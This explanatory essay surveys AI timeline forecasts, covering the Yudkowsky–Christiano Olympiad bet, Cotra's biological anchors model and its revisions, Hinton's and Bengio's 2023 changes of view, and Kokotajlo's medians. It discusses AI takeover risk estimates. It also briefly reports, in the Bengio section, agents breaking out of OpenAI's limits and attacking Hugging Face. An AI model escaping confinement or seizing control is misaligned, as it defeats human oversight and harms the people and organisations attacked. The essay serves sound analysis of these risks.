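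Yudkowsky said in a comment under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had recently lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one of them that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won every public bet he made. So he asked to bet on the outcome he feared, half-jokingly hoping that Caplan would win again. He did admit that the world surviving to 2030 had intuitively seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that for years nobody else would take Yudkowsky's side, until one person did.

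In a 2021 criticism of a forecast based on the computing power of the brain, Yudkowsky called naming particular years harmful to clear thinking. In March 2023, however, he implied a rough time frame in *TIME*, where he responded to the open letter asking for a six-month pause by calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and he clearly did not expect to have that long. He also described a conversation with his partner about her daughter, who had just lost her first tooth, and the grief of thinking that the girl would not get to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so the passage implies that he expected the catastrophe before about 2035. He gave no probability, and he may have meant to convey fear more than to forecast.

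*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote with five others, gives the clearest range. The six would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human in the next year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. If moderate surprise means a chance of about 1 in 4, they put roughly 75% of the probability before 2045, and the median could fall anywhere from the late 2020s to the late 2030s. Readers cannot tell how well this joint statement matches Yudkowsky's own view.

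In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a conditional prediction. They divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. For example, no one can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt. They consider the arrival date of superintelligence a hard call, and human extinction an easy one if someone builds it with anything like present methods. The book therefore makes no timeline claim that time could refute, though its urgent call for an international ban suggests that they don't expect superintelligence to be centuries away.

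### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were debating whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for something to bet on. This was hard because they expected similar things over the next few years. The best bet they found was on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

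In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem on the paper, which is usually the sixth. His first guess for gold had been below 4%, and he raised it after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to commit to a higher number, which would make him lose more if no AI won gold. Yudkowsky didn't give one, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

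In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the answer to the question about gold was yes.

How much should this move someone who is unsure which man understands AI better? Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between the two views by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that one view gave to the event divided by the probability that the other gave:

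- AI wins gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, so the odds double in Yudkowsky's favor.
- AI does not win gold: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1, so the odds rise by about a tenth in Christiano's favor.

Someone who began at 50–50 should now favor Yudkowsky's view 67–33. Someone who gave his view 20% should move to 33%, and someone who gave it 80% should move to 89%. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Going from 10% to 90% confidence in one view requires the odds to grow 81-fold, which would take more than six independent results of this size, all pointing the same way.

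Even updating by a factor of two is probably too much. One commenter on Christiano's post thought 1.05 was closer to right, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He described the forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and as weak evidence about whether progress is smooth. He had also said in advance that he would update less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened.

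Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he also thought gold was unlikely. Another commenter gave 30%, which beat Yudkowsky's forecast by nearly as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. Early traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance at 58% before one of them bet it down to 40%.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which again doubles the odds. He had already made most of that change by the time the medal came.

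### Christiano's probabilities, 2022 to 2026

| When | Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover, with no deadline | 22% |
| October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030 | 15% |
| October 2023 | The same by 2040 | 40% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
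| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if companies build AI as fast as they can | about 50% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if development does not slow | about 1 in 3 |

Only four of these rows are about when a capability will arrive: the first, the two from October 2023 and the last. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that would capture most of a star's energy, and AI that could build one would be far beyond human level. The other rows are about AI taking control from people. Superintelligence could arrive and remain under control, or a takeover could follow it by years, so a takeover probability is not an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

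The 2023 takeover figure comes from Christiano's post *My views on "doom"*. Longterm Wiki describes the views in it as rough, personal and prone to fluctuate as new considerations arise. Christiano tied the post's estimates to the building of powerful AI, not to dates, so someone who expected such AI in 2100 could have agreed with all of them.

In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, he expects that six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared. He believes the result would be superintelligence, and that without better methods people would permanently lose control of it.

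In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton also gave a stark warning there, Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. According to Paul Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person is against the US military. Asked how high the risk was, he said "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

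That coin flip assumes that neither companies nor governments slow down, while the 15% from September allowed for the chance that they do, so the two numbers don't show that Christiano's three-year risk more than tripled. His one-year estimates are easier to compare, because both allow for some slowing. They rose from 4% to about 10% in ten weeks, which multiplies the odds by between two and three. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano attributed the change to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

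Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving a larger figure, "maybe 20 percent" within a year. It covers anyone whose normal life stops because of misaligned AI, including through collateral damage, so it covers more than a takeover.

Christiano gave a chance of about 1 in 3 that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow, in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November. In 2022 he had given a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so the date by which he sees a chance of about a quarter to a third has moved at least twelve years earlier, provided development does not slow. He did not say that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027, and he did not give a median. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With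 Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016.

### Geoffrey Irving's essay

Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* for *TIME* in October 2026. Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision or giving a deadline. He writes that what people do "over the next two to 10 years" will determine the outcome. That places the decisions between 2028 and 2036 but does not date the AI's arrival. He would hardly choose that period if he expected such AI only in the 2060s, so he presumably expects it much sooner, but a reader cannot infer a median from the essay. His reason for acting now is close to Yudkowsky's in 2017. He does not expect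 the basic disagreements about AI to be settled until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause before then.

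## Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky: a published model and its revisions

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made her probabilities easier to check than Christiano's, whose reasoning readers mostly cannot check. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calculates when transformative AI might arrive and includes a spreadsheet, so readers can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, advised on the project. Cotra released it in September 2020 as a draft that did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view.

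### How the model works

Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, she chose computation because it is easier to measure than data or ideas, and because many neural network designs began to work well only when researchers could run them on much more of it. Computation is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs in 2020 used about 10²³.

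Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she looked for ways to count the computation that went into producing one. She found six, the "biological anchors", and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
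| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, on tasks lasting hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, on tasks lasting months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
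| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. That takes seconds for completing a sentence but may take years for learning a new profession. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She then projected how much developers would spend, how cheap computation would become, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount of computation required. The simplified example below uses the anchor with the most weight.

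1. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. A training example lasts about 9 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, and training takes roughly 10¹⁴ examples. Multiplied together, these give about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
2. Cotra assumed that in 2025 the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 75 million, or about 26 doublings.
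3. Spending doubles every 2 years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 years. Together they close 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4 doublings a year.
4. 26 ÷ 1.4 is about 19 years, so the training run becomes affordable in about 2044.

By then the run would cost about $650 billion. Cotra allowed less, because she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her full model also slows the other trends as they approach limits, and it combines all the anchors. It gives an 8% chance that the computation is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

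A developer who can afford the computation may still not have built the AI. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when regulation or other obstacles could cause delays, and too pessimistic about later decades, when researchers might have found cheaper methods. Her own estimate was a 15% chance by 2036, and in an interview she gave a median of 2055.

### Karnofsky and MacAskill bring it to the public

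In 2021 Karnofsky published *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI might soon automate the work that drives science and technology, which could make this century the most important in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also on Cold Takes, he described Cotra's forecast as the one "I find most informative" but counted its complexity against it.

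Cotra's model was one of several inputs to Karnofsky's forecast. In Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he also reads the survey of AI researchers as implying about a 20% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2060. His own figure for 2036 was more cautious than the researchers' answers. He had published much more reasoning by 2021, but the early end of his forecast had barely moved since 2016, when he gave at least 10% within 20 years. Others adopted the numbers, including, at first, the forecaster Eli Lifland.

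The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, drew on Cotra's report in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argued that nobody could confidently rule out AGI within the next fifty years. In March 2025, he and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people should start preparing now. In 2022 MacAskill was arguing for taking AGI seriously though it might be decades away, but the 2025 argument is hard to make sense of unless AGI might be much closer.

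### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a set of imaginary conversations that starts in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the latest version of Moravec's mistake. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also argued that the requirement depends on what researchers know. Nobody could build a working airplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920 because they had learned how. A forecaster in 1900 would have learned little about when that would happen by measuring the muscles of birds.

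Yudkowsky also thought the estimate of 2050 was too late, because researchers would have three decades to look for better methods and would probably find some.

Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra did not make. She had asked when one very expensive route to AI would become affordable, and someone might find a cheaper one sooner. She had not predicted that anyone would build AI by copying the amount of computation in a brain. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting a likely upper limit on how far away transformative AI was.

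This is a good defense against the charge that the anchors are arbitrary, but it fits awkwardly with Karnofsky's forecast. If the model gives something like a latest plausible date, his best guess should fall before the model's median of 2052, but he put the 50% point at 2060.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She now gave about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. For 2036, that is a threefold increase in the odds. She listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance:

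- **A lower bar.** She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially science. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly produce AI that could do the rest. If ten years of work remained and AI sped the field up tenfold, one year would remain.
- **Less need for long training tasks.** AI that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so short training tasks might suffice.
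- **Scaled-up language models.** She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a much larger version of existing language models would be enough.
- **Feedback from profits and automation.** Useful AI attracts investment and speeds up research, and her original trends left this out.
- **No wall.** Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years.
- **Fast benchmark progress.** Some results had come sooner than forecasters expected.
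- **A correction to prices.** She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

Cotra did not say how many years each reason contributed. In the simplified path above, the price correction alone accounts for about two and a half years. The first reason comes close to changing the definition, but she was still forecasting the same upheaval, reached by a shorter route.

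She also saw reasons to lengthen her timelines, but thought them much weaker. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products, and new findings suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed.

Cotra was unusually open about the pressures on her judgment. She had an incentive to revise her dates slowly, because a large revision would make people doubt her earlier reasoning. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She could not say which bias was stronger.

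### Her forecasts since then

In a later forum comment, Cotra said her dates were a year or two later than another forecaster's. That implies about a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2031 or 2032, of AI that can speed up AI research tenfold. A reader noted that these probabilities were about five times what her 2020 model gave for the same years. The comparison is rough because the newer milestone is easier to reach than transformative AI, which exaggerates the revision, and because the old model dated when the training would become affordable, some years before the AI itself would arrive, which understates it. Her median for transformative AI probably still moved to the 2030s, since she is unlikely to expect decades between a tenfold speedup and transformative AI.

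Most of Cotra's recent public forecasts cover a single year. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she scored the predictions she had made in December 2024 about the end of 2025. Her predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

Cotra also underestimated AI capabilities in her forecasts for 2026. She was working at METR, which rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. On 14 January she forecast how long a task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". That summer, after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she revisited her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In *Hurtling through 2026*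 (2026), she wrote that she at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Neither post relied on a new idea about how AI works, and in both she was responding to measured progress that exceeded her earlier forecasts.

### Which assumption failed

Nobody can score the forecast yet because its median is still decades away, but five years of data exist on its inputs. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed that data in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

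Cotra came close on both spending and the price of computation, although a critic quoted in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had thought $1 billion too high for a 2025 training run. She badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting training to become about 30% more efficient each year when the real gain was about 200%, a tripling. The computation available to developers also grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because they ran training for longer, which she had not modeled. The combined gain was about 10.7-fold a year.

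In the simplified path, the combined gain was only 2.6-fold a year. Raising it to 10.7-fold moves the end of the path from 2044 to about 2033. In 2025, the researcher John Crox did the calculation properly, using Epoch AI's data and a version of the model that Tom Davidson had extended in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development. He got 2030, compared with 2043 from Davidson's own inputs.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an AI nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

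Some people saw the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained in 2022 that such an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, including this one. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reran the model with faster algorithmic progress and other changes, and got a median AGI date of 2030 or earlier.

The same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, which is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's objection. When Daniel Kokotajlo recalled getting about 2030 from it with his own inputs, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be true. The anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, too wide a range to identify the decade on their own. But the model showed which quantities mattered, and people could then measure them.

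The anchors also turned out to matter less than either side thought. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about two and a half years at 2.6-fold annual growth, and by about one year at 10.7-fold.

Yudkowsky appears to have been right that 2050 was too late, and Karnofsky's figure of "more than 10%" by 2036 looks far too low. But Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander found no such shift by early 2026. AI had improved mostly through the growth in computation and efficiency that Cotra tracked, which was much faster than she projected.

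## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: the revision of 2023 and after

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shortened their timelines in 2023, after new AI systems did things that neither had expected to see so soon. Neither used a forecasting model, whereas Cotra had revised her dates by changing the inputs of one that anyone could rerun. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and in 2019 they received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. News of their revisions reached far more people than Cotra's spreadsheet did, mostly because of their reputations.

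### Hinton before 2023

In *The New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of Bostrom, Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In 2023 he said he had previously thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, which roughly matches his 2015 estimate.

Hinton's best-known forecast of that period was much too early. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists still read scans in 2026. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he restated the forecast to mean that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years, called it "a bad prediction" and explained what had gone wrong.

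Hinton's first mistake was about demand. The radiologist's time is a significant part of what a scan costs, so when AI speeds up the reading, scans get cheaper and hospitals do more of them. If each reading takes half as long and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. His second mistake was about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student, a qualified doctor who did not much like people and had chosen radiology so that he could interpret scans all day. Other radiologists also discuss treatment with patients.

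Hinton still thinks AI will end up reading nearly all scans, but says he was "way early". He gave no new date, so nobody can score the amended forecast. He had misjudged medicine and its economics, not neural networks, which he understood as well as anyone. His mistakes are a reason for caution about any forecast of AI's effect on jobs, and a weaker reason for caution about forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

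### Spring 2023

Hinton revised his timeline in public over about six weeks. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. He left Google at the end of April, and in early May he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought it was 30 to 50 years away. Days later he posted a prediction of 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". That range starts 25 years earlier and ends 30 years earlier than the one he had rejected in the *Times*.

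The Chinese essayist 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, retraces Hinton's reasons for changing his view. The main one was a comparison of how digital models and people share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different material and then pool what they have learned by merging the changes to their internal settings, which works because the copies are identical. People have to pass on what they know through speech and writing, which is very slow. Hinton had long assumed that the brain was the better learner, but early in 2023 he came to think that digital intelligence might already be better and merely smaller.

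Hinton was also struck that models of GPT-4's generation could reason through several steps and explain why a joke was funny. He took such explanations as a sign that the models understood the jokes. Through Ilya Sutskever, a former student who had co-founded OpenAI, he had an early view of how fast the work was going.

Unlike Cotra's reasons, Hinton's don't include a rate of progress. A forecaster with a measured trend can pick a threshold and calculate when the trend will cross it. Hinton's argument about shared learning concerns how capable digital minds could become, and the jokes were evidence of how capable they already were, but neither shows how quickly AI will get from one point to the other. They are good reasons to drop "30 to 50 years", but they don't support "5 to 20" in particular, and he was right to say that he had little confidence in it.

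In a December 2025 television interview reported by Fortune (2025), Hinton said that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that in a few years it would handle software projects that take a month of labor. This forecast fits the trend, since going from a one-hour task to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years. But a machine that can do a month of programming is not yet smarter than people at everything, so the trend supports an earlier date for superhuman AI only with a further argument about what such a machine would lead to.

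*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a partial argument of that sort that Hinton made in May 2026. AlphaGo first imitated expert players, then became far better than them by generating its own games to learn from. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with beliefs. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found an error to correct without needing new data. This is a response to people who expect progress to stall when companies run out of text. In mathematics a system can check its own conclusions, but it is much less clear how well the method works elsewhere.

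### Whether Hinton's date has moved since

| When he spoke | What he said | Arrival dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029–2044 |
| April 2025 | "a good chance" of 10 years or less | by 2035 |
| May 2026 | AI ahead of the best mathematicians within a decade | by 2036 |
| May 2026 | AI approaching Einstein's level, thinking of the next 20 years | by 2046 |
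| September 2026 | Perhaps 10 years, or less | by 2036 |

Hinton's April 2025 range was a year later at both ends than the one he gave in May 2023. The marketing news site PPC Land called the 2025 range a "significant acceleration" on what he had said two years before, which is true compared with his March 2023 interview, but he had already shortened that estimate by May. His added remark about a good chance within ten years doesn't show a revision either, since 2035 is about the middle of the May 2023 range. His estimate had barely changed, even though he told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he thought and mentioned models that reason step by step and agents that can act in the world.

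Hinton's estimates shortened somewhat in 2026. He spoke to the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, and 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, says he had once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or even less. He added that others' estimates were much shorter. The report presents these figures as the time until a possible catastrophe, but they closely follow what he had been saying about smarter-than-human AI. The far end of his range moved from 2043 or 2044 to about 2036. He had also said "ten years or less" in April 2025, when it would have meant 2035, so his central guess has stayed in the mid-2030s, about ten years away.

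His remarks in May fit this poorly, because it is odd to expect AI to be smarter than people by 2036 if it may take until 2046 to approach Einstein. He may have meant twenty years as an outer limit, or he may set the bar for "smarter than us" below Einstein. He has never said exactly what milestone his dates refer to, so a difference of several years between two of his statements could come from the wording. The decade he allowed for mathematics already looks too long, given the many AI results that autumn.

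Hinton's best-known estimate, a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, measures risk but is easy to mistake for a timeline. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reports that the BBC asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, of more than a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. Hinton said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Lichtenberg reports that the 10% to 20% covers thirty years. If both reports are right, at least half of the danger Hinton sees over thirty years falls in the first ten, which fits an arrival date in the mid-2030s better than one in the 2040s. But he has called the 10% to 20% "just a wild guess", so this inference is weak.

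Hinton has also given deadlines for preparing. In 2024, in the Nobel Prize interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that people needed to work out "in the next few years" whether they could deal with the threat of AI taking over. In October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he thought there might be only a year or two left to set up regulation and safety testing, especially as AI starts to help build its successors. A week later *The Guardian* quoted him as saying that people had a couple of years to adapt. These deadlines are compatible with expecting superintelligence in 2036, since new laws take years to pass and to work.

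By November Hinton seemed less sure of his ten-year estimate. Before a meeting of European ministers in Dublin, he said he had been telling people that AI might overtake them within a decade. Then he heard Christiano, who spent much of his career on AI safety, talk of possibly 18 months, which he found frightening (Sanganee 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, in the Danish newspaper B.T.). At the Toronto lectures that week, Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, Field reports. He also told Channel 4 News that he thinks AI that can develop its next version without human help is close (Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He did not replace "ten years" with another number on any of these occasions, so his stated estimate remained later than Christiano's.

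### Bengio

Bengio was among the early critics of Bostrom's book. ChatGPT changed his mind because it could hold a conversation so well that people had trouble telling it from a person. In March 2023 he signed the letter that asked for a six-month pause. In May he published an essay on how AI might escape human control. Much like Hinton, he argued that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could take in far more information and share it with other computers far faster.

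In July 2023, Bengio told a subcommittee of the US Senate that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and many others now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He was most worried by the five-year case, which would mean 2028, because he thought preparing would take longer than that.

Bengio's old and new ranges both include "decades", so his revision differs a little from Hinton's. He could have kept much the same median without changing anything he told the senators. But he had clearly given up the belief that human-level AI would not come soon, which had been the reason for leaving the problem to later researchers.

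In August 2023 Bengio wrote about why he had taken so long to worry about the dangers of AI. He had known the arguments for years without taking them to heart. He explained that researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of might do enormous harm, and easier to look away. He thought the same pressure was affecting colleagues who still dismissed the risk. That may well be so, but a psychological explanation of why people disagree is not evidence that they are wrong. Someone who had simply become too worried would probably explain their earlier calm in the same way.

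In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter that proposed an international organization, which would decide how securely developers must confine models with hacking skills and would keep a log of any breakouts (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Some agents had already broken out of OpenAI's limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so signing the letter requires no view about when superintelligence will arrive. The letter does not show whether Bengio's timeline has changed since 2023.

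### Why believe them?

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on a *New York Times* podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and added that Hinton's extinction figure had no basis in science. Huang argued that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that people would not get on a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

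Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is too strong. The radiologist forecast failed, but the range Hinton gave in 2023 begins in 2028, so it can't be called wrong yet. The stronger criticism is that knowing how to build a system is a different skill from knowing when people will build a much better one. Great scientists have been badly wrong about the second, including Rutherford and Fermi, who misjudged nuclear energy while leading the field. Hinton has erred in both directions, since he was too early about radiologists and probably decades too late about human-level AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, thinks the warnings are mistaken, so the award is not enough to show who is right.

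Expertise in AI seems to help with forecasting, since AI researchers did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison. But that comparison covered groups over short periods, so it is weak evidence of whether two particular researchers can forecast ten years ahead.

Defenders of Hinton and Bengio reply that both men revised their views against their own interest. They had every reason to keep believing that their life's work was good for the world, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. That account of Hinton's departure is a little too simple. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh, he says that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. He was 75 and had been working half time. Warning people has also brought both men a much larger audience, though it was probably unpleasant to tell colleagues that their field might kill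 everyone.

Even if Hinton and Bengio had given up a great deal by revising their views, that would be evidence of their sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong about dates. Such evidence is most useful against the suspicion that talk of powerful AI is marketing. Huang also had an interest, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that Hinton wants to slow down, but that doesn't make him wrong either.

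Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is stronger evidence than their fame. Both knew neural networks very well, and the systems did things they had thought such systems could not yet do. This is a reason to move toward earlier dates, as Cotra did when models kept exceeding her forecasts. It should count for less than two independent signals, though, because Hinton and Bengio had worked on the same ideas for decades and were reacting to the same handful of models in the same few months.

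Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate," though he thought it would be silly to say that the chance of extinction was only 1%.

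## Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their timelines several times a year, usually with reasons, whereas Hinton's dates come from remarks to interviewers. In January 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, listed the median dates it could find for both men back to 2018. The group also builds models that estimate arrival dates from measurements of AI, so readers can see which measurement changed a date.

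Kokotajlo first became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 story about the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the publication date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 after a public dispute with the company and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative, joined him.

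### Their dates since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland now use "AGI" to mean what they call *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older dates refer to other events, and Lifland calculated some of them years later from probabilities that Kokotajlo had given at the time. A date without a month counts as the middle of that year.

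| When | Kokotajlo's median | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Another event: the "point of no return", when people can no longer change the outcome |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His own later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI that year |
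| November 2023 | 2027 | Another event: AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and a slowdown in pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding |

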